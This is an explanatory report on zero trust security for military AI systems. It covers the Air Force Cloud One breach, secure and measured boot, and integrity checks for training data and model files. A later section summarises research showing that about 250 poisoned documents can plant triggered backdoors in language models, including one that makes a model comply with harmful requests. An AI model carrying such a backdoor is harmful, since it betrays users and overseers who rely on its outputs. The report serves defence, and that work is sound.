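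The Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) reviewed the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that only five had fully addressed the federal guidance it tested against. The agencies blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. The comparison with the Air Force is rough, because the report judges plans rather than working defences and leaves out the Pentagon, which has its own strategy and a much larger budget. Still, the findings suggest that the Air Force's trouble is not unusual.

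### Where AI fits in

AI appears in the 2022 strategy mainly as something to protect, alongside cloud services and command systems. Much of the programme applies to AI without changes. A model server is a program and the model's weights are a file, so the same rules apply to them as to a payroll system.

The strategy describes people who choose military targets working with data that is "trusted, tagged, and labeled", so that a gateway can check each file's label against each person's rights. These labels don't carry over to the weights of a model trained on the files. Suppose the Pentagon tunes a model on 10,000 secret reports, and an analyst has the right to read 9,000 of them. The gateway can stop her from opening the other 1,000, but the model has learned from all 10,000, and its weights have no labels linking them to particular reports. The gateway can therefore only allow or deny her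 access to the whole model. If it allows access, she may get an answer that draws on a report she isn't allowed to open.

To avoid this, the owner can tune the model only on reports that every one of its users may read, which means either a less useful model or several separate ones. Or the owner can leave the reports out of training and have the system look them up when an analyst asks a question, using that analyst's access rights. The second option lets the gateway keep controlling access to each document, but answers are slower and the model can answer less without looking things up. It also creates a new place to make the mistakes described earlier, because the search program needs access to everything and must apply the analyst's rights instead of its own.

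The Pentagon has not yet explained publicly how it wants to handle such cases. In July 2025 it issued the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which adapts its ordinary cybersecurity process to AI systems. The guide states that it does not address how zero trust and AI fit together. A programme manager for a system like Maven therefore has one set of rules for AI and another for zero trust, and must work out alone how to combine them.

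Congress addressed AI security that December in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems within 180 days. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the contractors that supply them, including protection for model weights. The framework fills a gap, because the Pentagon's zero trust deadlines apply only to the Pentagon, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini keep the original weights in their own data centres. A thief could copy them there without passing through a military gateway. It is unclear whether the department has finished either document.

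### The Cloud One breach

On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google and runs scores of applications. Many deal with pay, personnel and spare parts, but one collates air defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

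Cloud One was supposed to be a zero trust system, and in 2024 Air Force Materiel Command advertised it as "pre-enabled" for zero trust compliance. A year earlier, its leaders had boasted of a "100% success rate" against a "staggering" number of attempts to get in, a claim that fits poorly with the zero trust principle of "assume breach".

Nearly everything known about the breach comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is a Reuters story, published by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). The Associated Press followed a day later with a calmer account, published by ABC News as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Bernstein (2026) then interviewed officials and experts about the breach at a security conference for Military Times' *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*. The three accounts differ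 on several points.

| | The Straits Times (Reuters) | ABC News (AP) | Bernstein (Military Times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Five, all anonymous | One, anonymous | Earlier reporting, plus named experts |
| Timing | Discovery "within the past month or so" | Break-in in "early 2026" | Discovery "earlier this year" |
| How it came to light | During an upgrade | Not stated | While contractors were patching a flaw |
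| Harm | Unknown; wide disruption | "Minor nuisance"; nothing classified or mission-critical | Not stated |

The dates may not conflict, because AP's source dated the break-in while Reuters' sources dated its discovery, and October or November is still "earlier this year". But if both sources are right, the hackers were inside Cloud One for about six months or more before anyone noticed, which would be a poor result for a system meant to monitor every session.

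The accounts of the harm are harder to reconcile. AP's source called it a minor nuisance and said the military had already dealt with the threat. Reuters' sources described an extensive response. The Air Force paused the move of back-office applications to Cloud One, took administrator rights away from some users and called in Cyber Command to assess the damage. It also blocked updates to applications already on the platform, just as the technology industry was disclosing a batch of serious software flaws. Both accounts could be true if the hackers did little harm but the defenders, unable to be sure of that, imposed broad restrictions.

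The Pentagon has not officially confirmed any of this, and the Air Force declined to discuss specific systems. Ryan McArthur, a senior official in the Pentagon's technology office, told Military Times that the reporting relied on "leaked information that shouldn't have gone out", which seems to imply that the breach happened. Reuters could not find out who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data.

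One of Reuters' sources said the hackers used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software that configures the rest of the system. In theory, the source said, the hackers could have used that access to check which aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going, though nobody has shown that they did.

The access hackers gain by breaching a control plane depends on what it controls. *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform* (Deutscher, 2026) describes two common kinds, one that starts and stops programs and another that directs network traffic. Nobody has said publicly which kind the hackers reached, or whether they could change settings or only view them. Viewing settings would show them how the system is laid out, while changing settings might let them create a new program and give it a genuine identity.

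This would defeat the rule that protected the invented targeting model's weights from the stolen dashboard account. An intruder in charge of the control plane could have the system issue an account with access to the weights instead of stealing one. The certificate would be valid, and the gateway would open an encrypted path to the weights as designed. The logs might look normal. None of the reports says that the hackers who breached Cloud One did anything like this, and none mentions the theft of an AI model. Still, this risk is why the keys that unlock a valuable model should be kept where the control plane cannot reach them.

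### Kindervag's reply

John Kindervag, who coined the term zero trust, was at the same conference. He is now chief evangelist at Illumio, which sells microsegmentation. He told Bernstein that "if a system that calls itself zero trust fails, it's a policy failure" somewhere in the process, though he wasn't referring specifically to Cloud One. An obvious objection is that if every failure is attributed to bad policy, no failure could count against zero trust.

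Whether the objection holds depends on what "policy" means. In a perfect system, the requests that the rules allow are exactly the ones the system lets through. When the tired engineer in the earlier example wrote a rule that was too broad, the rules themselves allowed the theft of the weights, which is a policy failure in the plain sense. A software flaw can instead let through a request that the rules forbid, because the program enforcing them is broken. If Reuters' source is right, Cloud One sounds more like this second case.

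Kindervag could often fairly answer that some other rule should have kept the hackers away from the flawed software, but that answer doesn't work for every component. If any application on Cloud One could send traffic to the control plane, somebody had left open a path that should be closed under the NIST design. A gateway, however, has to accept messages from people it hasn't checked yet, because its job is to check them. Anyone who can send it a message can therefore reach a flaw in the part that reads those messages, and no access rule can prevent that. Calling this a policy failure would mean counting buying faulty software or patching it late as policy failures too, and the term would then cover every way a computer can go wrong.

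Zero trust as the Pentagon describes it is easier to test. The department promised in 2022 that intruders could "no longer roam freely" and that it would contain the damage quickly. A break-in alone doesn't violate either promise, because under its strategy everyone must presume one. The test is how far the intruder can go and for how long. For example, if friendly hackers start from one stolen account on a platform with 200 applications, the design has worked if the change to zero trust cuts the number they can reach from 150 to three. It has failed if they can still reach 140, and it matters little whose policy was to blame.

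The Pentagon could run this test on its own networks and measure success by the result instead of by counting activities. Kindervag complained to Bernstein that many people, "especially inside the government", treat zero trust as a checklist when it is a strategy. His complaint applies to the Pentagon's programme, whose main public measure of success is a checklist with 91 items.

The Cloud One investigators presumably have the evidence that outsiders lack: which rules were in force, what the hackers could reach from the control plane and when the first alarm went off. They could also test Kindervag's claim by looking for a rule that would have kept the hackers out of the control plane while letting Cloud One do its job. If anyone can name one, he is right about this case. Otherwise, the weakness is in the design, which puts so much authority in one place that a single flaw there can defeat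 the other defences.

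## Secure boot and measured boot

The gateways and policy engines in a zero trust network are programs running on computers. An intruder who can change what one of these computers loads at startup can bypass the program's rules, because the intruder's code runs first and can alter whatever loads after it. Security engineers call this kind of malware a bootkit. It starts before any antivirus software, and some bootkits survive reinstalling the operating system.

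Secure boot can keep out a bootkit by blocking any start-up program that lacks a valid digital signature. Measured boot records a hash of each program, without blocking any, in a form that later programs cannot rewrite, so it can expose a bootkit that got in.

### From power-on to the AI software

A processor cannot check the first code it runs, because nothing is running yet that could do the checking. The chain therefore starts with a root of trust, a small piece of code that the manufacturer builds into the chip so that nobody can change it. One-time fuses beside it hold the hash of a public key. On a well-protected server, the rest goes like this:

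1. The fixed code uses that key to check the firmware, the software on the motherboard that gets the hardware working.
2. The firmware sets up memory, storage, graphics and network cards. Many cards carry a small driver of their own, called an option ROM, which the firmware checks before running it.
3. The firmware chooses a disk to start from and checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
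4. The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it.
5. The kernel checks its drivers and, if the owner has arranged it, the program that runs the AI model.

UEFI is the standard firmware on PCs and servers, and its Secure Boot feature covers the middle of this chain. According to the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware enforces checks only as far as the bootloader, and software is responsible for any checks after that. Bootloaders usually check the kernel, and some kernels then check drivers, depending on how the owner has configured them. A server can therefore correctly report that Secure Boot is on and still start an unchecked AI program. The model file also needs its own signature check.

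Some machines also skip checks to save time. The NSA explains that in a fast boot, the firmware may not check components that it uses often or that have not changed, such as a storage controller. A data centre that restarts its servers once a month can easily run the slower, complete check, but the choice is harder for a drone that has to be in the air within seconds.

### Four lists of keys and hashes

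UEFI firmware decides what may run by consulting four stores.

| Store | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate, normally from the computer's maker | Approves changes to the KEK |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | A few certificates, normally from Microsoft and the maker | Approve changes to the db and dbx |
| Allow list (db) | Certificates and hashes | Identifies programs that may run |
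| Deny list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes | Identifies programs that may not run |

A program may run only if it matches the db and does not match the dbx. It matches a list if the list contains its hash or a certificate that validates its signature. The dbx takes precedence, so adding one hash to it can block a single bad program without revoking the certificate that validates thousands of good ones.

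The PK and KEK are the most valuable keys to steal, even though the firmware does not use them to check programs. Someone with the private half of the PK can install their own KEK, use it to add a certificate to the db, and then sign any program they like.

PKfail, which the security firm Binarly disclosed in 2024, is an example of this danger. Manufacturers had shipped hundreds of computer models with a test certificate as the PK, although the certificate's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST". The matching private key had leaked, and its password was weak. Anyone who obtained the key could bypass Secure Boot on all of those models.

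A leaked signing key can do lasting damage if the fixed code at the start of the boot chain relies on it. In 2023, thieves who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys used to sign its firmware, including some for Intel's Boot Guard, which performs the first check in the chain. Hashes of the matching public keys are stored in fuses that can be written only once, so MSI could not replace them in machines it had already sold.

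The NSA describes giving each particularly sensitive machine its own PK. A stolen key then compromises only one machine, but the owner has to sign every KEK change separately for each device. That would be tedious for 100,000 office laptops but looks worthwhile for the few dozen servers that hold a targeting model.

### Old programs with valid signatures

BlackLotus, a bootkit that became notorious in 2023, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows bootloader and needed no stolen key. Microsoft had fixed the flaw, but as the NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* explains, it had not added the old bootloaders to the dbx, so their signatures were still valid. An attacker with control of a fully patched machine could put an old bootloader back, restart, and exploit the flaw that the patch had removed. The infected machine still reported that Secure Boot was active and enforcing.

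On many machines, the memory set aside for the dbx was too small to list every vulnerable bootloader. Each entry takes 48 bytes (a 32-byte hash and a 16-byte label), so a 32-kilobyte store holds fewer than 700. Microsoft eventually dealt with the threat through patches and new checks in the bootloader itself instead.

Rollback protection solves the space problem with a version number. The machine stores a minimum version, *m*, in a counter that can only increase, and runs a program of version *v* only if its signature is valid and *v ≥ m*. If version 8 fixes a flaw, the maker raises *m* to 8, and the machine rejects every earlier version without storing any new hashes. Linux and Windows have both adopted forms of this. It also suits small devices. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes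 an embedded bootloader that combines signature checks with rollback protection.

The drawback is that the owner can't go back to an older version either. If version 9 turns out to blind a drone's camera in cold weather and the minimum is already 9, the fleet has to wait for version 10. An armed force would be wise to test a new version on a few aircraft before raising the minimum on the rest.

New cases of signed but faulty programs keep appearing. In January 2025 the security firm ESET disclosed that a Microsoft-signed component of several recovery tools would load unsigned programs. By September ESET had found ransomware that exploited this flaw, but had seen no attacks on real victims. In June 2025 Binarly disclosed a flaw in a signed tool from DT Research, which makes rugged tablets. An attacker who already had administrator rights could use the tool to turn off Secure Boot's checks.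 The tool would run on almost any computer that accepted Microsoft's certificate for outside software, including other manufacturers' computers. Microsoft added 14 hashes to the dbx.

Most computers accept much software at boot that their owners never use, and any of it may contain a flaw that attackers can exploit. The NSA notes that some Linux systems remove the certificate for Windows bootloaders. An AI server that runs only Linux does not need that certificate, and removing it prevents an attacker from starting an old Windows bootloader on the server. In 2020 the agency urged administrators of military and national security systems to customise Secure Boot in this way, rather than switch it off, when it caused compatibility problems, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases UEFI Secure Boot Customization report*.

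### Files that nobody signs

Boot programs also read unsigned files, and a flaw in the code that reads them can let an attacker bypass secure boot. BootHole, disclosed in 2020, was such a flaw in GRUB, the usual Linux bootloader. GRUB reads its settings from a text file that is unsigned because administrators need to edit it. The NSA explains that a malformed settings file could make GRUB run whatever code an attacker wanted, even though GRUB's signature was valid. As with BlackLotus, some older machines had too little memory for all the dbx entries added in response.

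LogoFAIL, which Binarly disclosed in December 2023, was the same kind of mistake one stage earlier in the boot process. Many computers show their maker's logo while they start, and the firmware code that read the image had flaws. An attacker who could replace the logo with a malformed image could run code inside the firmware before it checked the bootloader. Most Dell computers were not exposed to this attack because their owners could not change the logo.

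Boot code should read as little unsigned data as possible. A military drone doesn't need a custom boot logo or a settings file that someone can edit in the field. Its maker can put fixed settings inside the signed program, though each change then requires a new signature.

### Certificates that expired in 2026

Nearly every Windows computer of the past decade shipped with the same Microsoft certificates from 2011, which have now expired. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* lists the expiration dates as June 24, 2026 for the KEK certificate and October 19 for the certificate that covers the Windows bootloader. The certificate for third-party software, which most versions of Linux rely on, expired on June 27.

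Computers with expired certificates still start, because the firmware does not enforce the expiry date when it checks a boot program. However, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the 2023 replacement certificates gets no more fixes for its boot manager and no new dbx entries. It cannot receive new dbx entries because each change to the dbx must be signed with a KEK, and a machine that has only the old certificate cannot verify signatures made with Microsoft's new key. Such a machine would continue to accept a newly discovered bootkit similar to BlackLotus.

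Most personal computers get the new certificates automatically, but servers don't. Windows Server 2025 machines that Microsoft has certified come with them. On other servers, Microsoft says administrators must update the certificates by hand. Installing the monthly Windows update puts the certificates on the machine, but loading them into the firmware is a separate step, as a Microsoft employee explained to confused administrators in March.

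Machines on classified networks are probably among the most likely to have missed the change, since they cannot download updates from the internet and their owners avoid unplanned restarts. A late update still works, and Microsoft confirms that the procedure stays the same after the expiry dates.

The NSA advises checking Secure Boot on every new machine, and the same checks could also find these stragglers. An administrator first confirms that Secure Boot is enforcing its rules, since it blocks nothing in "setup" or "audit" mode. The administrator then reads the four stores and looks for missing 2023 certificates, test certificates like the one in PKfail, and entries in the wrong store. For example, a hash meant for the dbx but placed in the db permits the program it was supposed to block. Restoring the factory settings or updating the firmware fixes most errors. If neither works, someone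 may have to visit each machine, which is slow in a large data centre and even slower on a ship.

### How a TPM records what ran

UEFI Secure Boot cannot prove its own state to anyone outside the machine, and BlackLotus showed that a machine's own status report can be wrong. Measured boot fills this gap. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and boot measurements and signs reports about them. The TPM has a set of registers, and the ones that record the boot chain start at zero when the machine powers on. No program can write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend one:

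*new register = H(old register || H(component))*

*H* is a hash function and *||* means joining two strings end to end. Each stage hashes the next one, extends the register with the result, and only then starts it. With firmware *F*, bootloader *B* and kernel *K*, the register goes through three values:

- *R₁ = H(0 || H(F))*
- *R₂ = H(R₁ || H(B))*
- *R₃ = H(R₂ || H(K))*

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit ones. Each extension multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last two digits. In the last column below, an attacker has replaced the bootloader.

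| Stage | Component's hash | Register in a normal boot | Register with the altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | None | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Bootloader | 17 normally, 64 if altered | 34 | 81 |
| Kernel | 58 | 96 | 25 |

The kernel is identical in both boots, but the register ends at 25 instead of 96 because the last calculation starts from a register value that was already wrong. Loading the right components in the wrong order would also change the result.

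The altered bootloader can't avoid detection by leaving out its own hash, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. The bootloader could try to correct the register afterwards. With the two-digit rule this is easy, because pretending to load another component with the hash 21 turns 25 back into 96. With SHA-256, finding a value that does the same is infeasible for any computer. This protection assumes that whatever takes the first measurement is sound. Altered firmware could record the hash of the genuine version instead of its own, so measured boot needs a root of trust just as much as secure boot does.

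Measured boot protects a system only if something acts on the recorded measurements. The TPM can hold the key to an encrypted disk and release it only when chosen registers have the expected values, a technique called sealing. If the disk holds a model's weights, a server with a tampered bootloader can still start but cannot read them. The TPM can also sign the register values so that another computer can check them, which is one form of attestation.

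The owner has to choose which registers to seal the key to. Register 7 records the four Secure Boot stores. It stays the same through most software updates, but it can also stay the same if an attacker swaps in an older bootloader signed with the same certificate. A different register records the bootloader's own hash and would change after such a swap, but every legitimate bootloader update also changes it and locks the disk until the owner reseals the key. The convenience of register 7 may be worth the risk on an office laptop, but the stricter choice looks better for a server that holds classified weights, as long as the staff plan to reseal the key after bootloader updates.

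Secure Boot, TPMs and disk encryption can each work without the others, so a machine with a TPM and an encrypted disk may still have Secure Boot turned off. The NSA warns that some administrators assume it is on.

Many small chips have no TPM but can use DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard that builds the measurements into the device's keys. Each chip has a unique secret that only the first code to run can read. In simplified form, that code computes *S₁ = H(device secret || H(firmware))*, locks the device secret away until the next restart, and passes *S₁* to the firmware. The firmware combines *S₁* with the hash of the next program, and so on. The device derives its working keys from the last result, so changing any component changes the keys, and the device can no longer open files encrypted with the old ones. A legitimate update also changes the keys, so the owner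 needs a plan for replacing them.

The device secret may be stored in fuses or come from a physical unclonable function. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi explain that microscopic manufacturing differences make each cell in a memory chip tend towards 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern works as a fingerprint, and the chip doesn't need to store the secret while it is off, which is useful for a drone that an enemy may capture. However, heat, voltage changes and ageing flip some bits, so the chip has to correct errors before it can use the pattern as a key.

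### GPUs and management controllers

An AI server contains many small computers besides its main processor, and UEFI Secure Boot checks only some of the code they run. It checks the option ROM of a graphics processor (GPU), because the main processor runs that code, but not the firmware that runs inside the GPU. The GPU has to check that firmware itself, using keys that its maker built in. A GPU normally holds the model's weights unencrypted in its memory while it works, so malicious firmware there might copy or change them even if every check on the main processor passed.

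Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100 in 2022, have their own root of trust and can sign a report of the firmware they loaded. But the buyer has no db or dbx (UEFI's lists of allowed and forbidden signatures) to edit on a GPU, so they depend entirely on Nvidia to protect its signing key and block old firmware versions.

The baseboard management controller is probably the more tempting target. This small computer on the motherboard stays on when the server is off, so that administrators can restart the server, install firmware or watch its screen remotely. An attacker who takes it over can do the same, and may be able to permanently disable the server. In 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in widely used controller software from AMI that let outsiders bypass the login. By June, CISA had added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited.

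Signature checks on these controllers have failed as well. In September 2025 Binarly disclosed two flaws in servers from Supermicro, a large supplier of AI hardware, that let an attacker with administrator access install malicious controller firmware. The update file specified which parts the checker would hash, so an attacker could have it check genuine code while the controller ran something else. One of the flaws also let an attacker bypass the controller's hardware root of trust. Supermicro issued fixes, but servers without them are still exposed. The management network should also have its own strict zone, since few people need to use it.

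Caliptra is an attempt to give all these chips a common root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as an open design that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. It checks and measures the first firmware a chip loads and uses DICE to give the chip an identity. Because the design is public, outside experts can look for mistakes before the chips are made, after which nobody can patch the fixed code. Buyers still can't tell from the design whether the factory followed it. Caliptra also doesn't protect the servers that the Pentagon and its suppliers already own.

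### Three testers and a Jetson

Drones and vehicles often use much simpler computers. *Multi-Vector Adversarial Testing of an AI-Orchestrated Zero Trust Methodology* (Coston, Hezel and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which is from the same family as the module in the Russian drone wreckage. Three testers worked separately and wrote down their findings before comparing them. They attacked the hardware, radio links, network and software, acted as ordinary and privileged insiders, and used attack code written by an AI model. They repeated these seven kinds of attack at three stages of protection.

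| Stage | State of the device | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As shipped, with a default password | All three testers got in, after 3.8 minutes on average, and took full control |
| 2 | Network access closed off | No way in over the network, but all three took full control through the removable memory card |
| 3 | Disk encryption, stronger Wi-Fi encryption, unused pins disabled, tighter administrator rights, protected logs | No successful attack |

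The network defences worked, so in the second stage the testers took out the memory card, changed a password on it with another computer, and put it back. Encrypting the card stopped this attack. This stage is the most instructive for military use because a soldier with a captured drone could carry out the same attack with no special equipment.

The clean result at stage 3 is less convincing. All three testers were affiliated with Cybectr, the company that developed both the method and the monitoring software under test, and Coston is its chief executive. Two of the testers did not know in advance which protections each stage had, but Coston and colleagues call the conflict of interest the study's most significant limitation and plan tests by outsiders. The testers used one type of device in a laboratory and recorded only four findings at the last stage. Their hardware attacks concentrated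 on the memory card, the console port and the pins, and a state laboratory would try much more on a captured weapon.

The method also takes an estimated 320 to 480 hours of work for the initial set-up, and security scans used 12 to 18 per cent of the device's processor. On a drone, this would leave less processing capacity for other tasks, such as running the video model.

Secure boot is not among the protections listed as new at stage 3, and disk encryption is weaker without it. The small program that unlocks the disk cannot be on the encrypted part, so an attacker who has the device for an hour could replace that program with one that copies the key at the next start. A drone has nobody on board to type a password, so it has to unlock its own disk, which is safe only if the hardware first checks the program that will receive the key. Jetson Orin modules support secure boot, but the company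 that builds a module into a product has to turn it on by burning its own key into the module's fuses.

### After the machine has started

A valid boot does not rule out attacks that begin afterwards. Suppose a model server starts with valid signatures and correct register values, and an intruder later exploits a flaw in the program that answers analysts' questions and takes control of it in memory. The registers do not change because nothing has restarted, so a report signed after the attack would still show the correct values. If Reuters' source is right that hackers entered Cloud One through a software flaw, every server on the platform could have started correctly that day.

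Linux can extend the record past start-up by hashing each program file before it runs. This would reveal a new program that the intruder installed, but not the hijacking of a program that was already running, because that program's file on disk is still the approved one.

Restarting a compromised server through an intact boot chain removes the malicious code if the intruder has left nothing on the disk, and secure boot makes it harder to plant code that survives a restart. A data centre with spare machines could restart its model servers one at a time every night without interrupting the analysts. However, the intruder can return after a restart if nobody has fixed the flaw that let them in.

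## Checking that models and data have not been changed

Secure boot normally checks the programs that run a model, but not the model's weights or the data it learned from. An attacker who alters the weights or the data can change what the model does without touching a program. This may be possible at several points between the raw data and the running model, and each point needs its own check.

| Step | Check | What can still get past it |
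|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Hashes, signatures and a ledger of changes | Data that was false from the start |
| Training | Ledger check before the run, tests after it | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Release | Supplier's signature on every file | A model that was bad when the supplier signed it |
| Loading | Comparison with approved hashes | A swap between the check and the loading |
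| Running | Error-correcting memory, repeated hashing | A change that does its harm before the next check |

### A ledger for training data

Suppose the Pentagon wants to train a model to find missile launchers in drone video, using a million frames that people have labelled "launcher", "truck" and so on. If the data's owner hashes each frame and its label on arrival, comparing hashes later will show whether anyone has swapped a picture or changed a label. The owner can also hash the list of hashes and sign that one value.

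The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which American agencies wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls for a ledger as well. People can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones, and anyone who edits the data signs the new version. Each entry records what changed, who changed it and the hash of the result. One way to build such a ledger is to extend a running hash with each entry, as a TPM extends its registers. If someone rewrites an old entry, the running hash no longer matches the signed copies. The NSA wants the ledger checked at the start of each training run. If the check fails, the owner should abort the run and audit the whole database.

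The ledger can't stop an authorised person from adding a false label, but it makes the damage easier to repair. If investigators discover that one labelling contractor worked for an enemy, the ledger shows which 4,000 frames that person labelled and which models were trained on them. Without it, the owner would have to distrust all one million frames.

Data from the web is harder to protect. Some large image collections are only lists of links, and the domain names in those links can expire. Anyone can then buy an expired domain and put different pictures there. The NSA warns that buying enough domains to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Publishing a hash of each picture beside its link stops this attack, because the downloader can discard any picture that doesn't match. However, this check also discards pictures that have been changed harmlessly,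 such as by resizing.

A hash does not protect against false edits that are already in the official copy of a dataset. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text at known times twice a month, so an attacker can insert false edits just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to remove them. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Pages gathered by a general web crawl have no original version to hash. The agency suggests trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many sites, and advises organisations that cannot check such data not to use it.

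### 250 poisoned documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison a model. For a large language model, that is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

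They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Some of the smaller models also got half or double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

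The team tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team measured the gibberish with perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

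The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference to the result. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

Gibberish is useful mainly for making a model unavailable, and users would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues therefore tried other behaviours on existing models. They taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make another comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The experiments did not test subtle backdoors in much larger models, so they do not show that 250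 documents would be enough to make an intelligence assistant understate the strength of one particular unit, for example.

The results cast doubt on advice from the NSA, which had suggested five months earlier adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. In the gibberish experiments, mixing more clean data in with the poison gave no protection. Training on clean data after the poison gradually weakened the German backdoor, by amounts that depended on how the team had mixed the poison in. The Pentagon might therefore weaken a supplier's backdoor by tuning the model on Pentagon reports, but it couldn't count on removing it.

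Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose the missile launcher model learned to label any launcher with a certain pattern on its roof as a truck. If none of the 10,000 test pictures contains the pattern, the model can get a perfect score. The NSA recommends watching for abrupt changes in performance as a sign of attack, but a backdoor causes no change until someone uses it.

One remedy for poisoned training data is to train several models on different data and investigate when they disagree. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, describes this method. Using several models requires more computing power, which a drone may not have, and the method fails if every model was trained on the same poisoned source. NCSC-NZ also reports that adversaries are already poisoning training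 data, but names no case.

### What a model signature covers

A finished model is usually a folder of files. The weights may fill dozens of them, and others hold the settings and the vocabulary for turning text into numbers. Signing only the weights would leave the other files unprotected, and someone could scramble the model's answers by reordering the vocabulary.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool in 2025 that signs the whole folder:

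1. The supplier runs the tool, which hashes every file and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. The supplier signs the manifest. This can be done with an ordinary private key, or with a short-lived certificate tied to an online identity and entered in a public log.
3. The supplier sends the manifest and signature along with the model.
4. The recipient's copy of the tool checks the signature, hashes every file again and looks for any that are missing, altered or extra.

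The public log lets a company notice if someone else has signed a model in its name. A classified network can't reach the log, so the Pentagon would probably use its own keys and certificates there.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the files are harmless. If a supplier unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents, its signature on the model would still be valid. NCSC-NZ similarly notes that hashes and signatures on data cannot reveal changes made before publication.

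The owner can add a second signature alongside the supplier's. NCSC-NZ recommends a model registry, a list of the exact versions that an organisation has tested and approved. If the Pentagon's testers sign each entry, a server can require both signatures. The supplier's signature shows where the model came from, and the testers' signature shows that a named office examined this version. Neither protects against a backdoor that the testers missed.

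Buyers can also ask for an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's data sources and known limitations. If a source is later found to be poisoned, they can check whether the model used it. The NSA wants suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but a supplier could sign this in good faith even if its data had been compromised without its knowledge.

The strongest check is to rebuild the model from its published data and code and compare the hashes. For a 70-billion-weight model, this would cost about as much as the original training. Rebuilding looks more realistic for a small drone detector, provided the developers remove the small random differences that normally occur between training runs.

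### Model files that run code

Some model files can run harmful code on the computer that opens them. Many models have been shared as pickle files because the format is convenient. Pickle, which is built into the programming language Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function on the machine. Opening a pickle file from an unknown source is therefore as risky as running a program from an unknown source.

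Scanners catch only some malicious files. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which such files still reached popular sharing sites, and the sites' security checks did not flag them.

Safer formats cannot contain code to run. A safetensors file starts with a short table listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. A program that reads the file copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. NCSC-NZ finds that such formats rarely have significant downsides and recommends them wherever possible.

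For older files, the loading software can refuse to load anything except weights. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, made this its default in early 2025. A few months later, its developers disclosed that in earlier versions a malicious file could run code even with this restriction on. An organisation that still needs a pickle file would be safer opening it once on an isolated machine, converting it to safetensors and signing the new version.

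A weights-only format doesn't make the rest of the folder safe, since a model may come with its own installation script or code for preparing inputs. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware in the weights, which antivirus programs may not scan. These pieces do nothing until another program reassembles them. NCSC-NZ notes that compressing or fine-tuning a model can break up hidden malware but often reduces performance somewhat. The owner then has to test and sign the model again, because every hash has changed.

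### Refusing to load

These records are useful only if something acts on a mismatch. In the earlier targeting model example, the model server reads 140 gigabytes of weights from a storage server at start-up. Its loading program should check the signed manifest, confirm that the version is in the registry, hash the weights, and stop if anything differs. The registry check also blocks an older model that has a valid signature but a known fault.

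Hashing takes little time. One processor core can hash roughly 2 gigabytes a second, so 140 gigabytes takes about 70 seconds, or less if several cores share the work. A 10-megabyte drone model takes a few milliseconds.

If a program hashes a file on the storage server and then reads it again to load it, an intruder who controls the server can supply the genuine file for the first reading and an altered one for the second. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The loading program can close the gap by copying each piece of the file into its own memory, hashing that copy, and then using only the copy it hashed.

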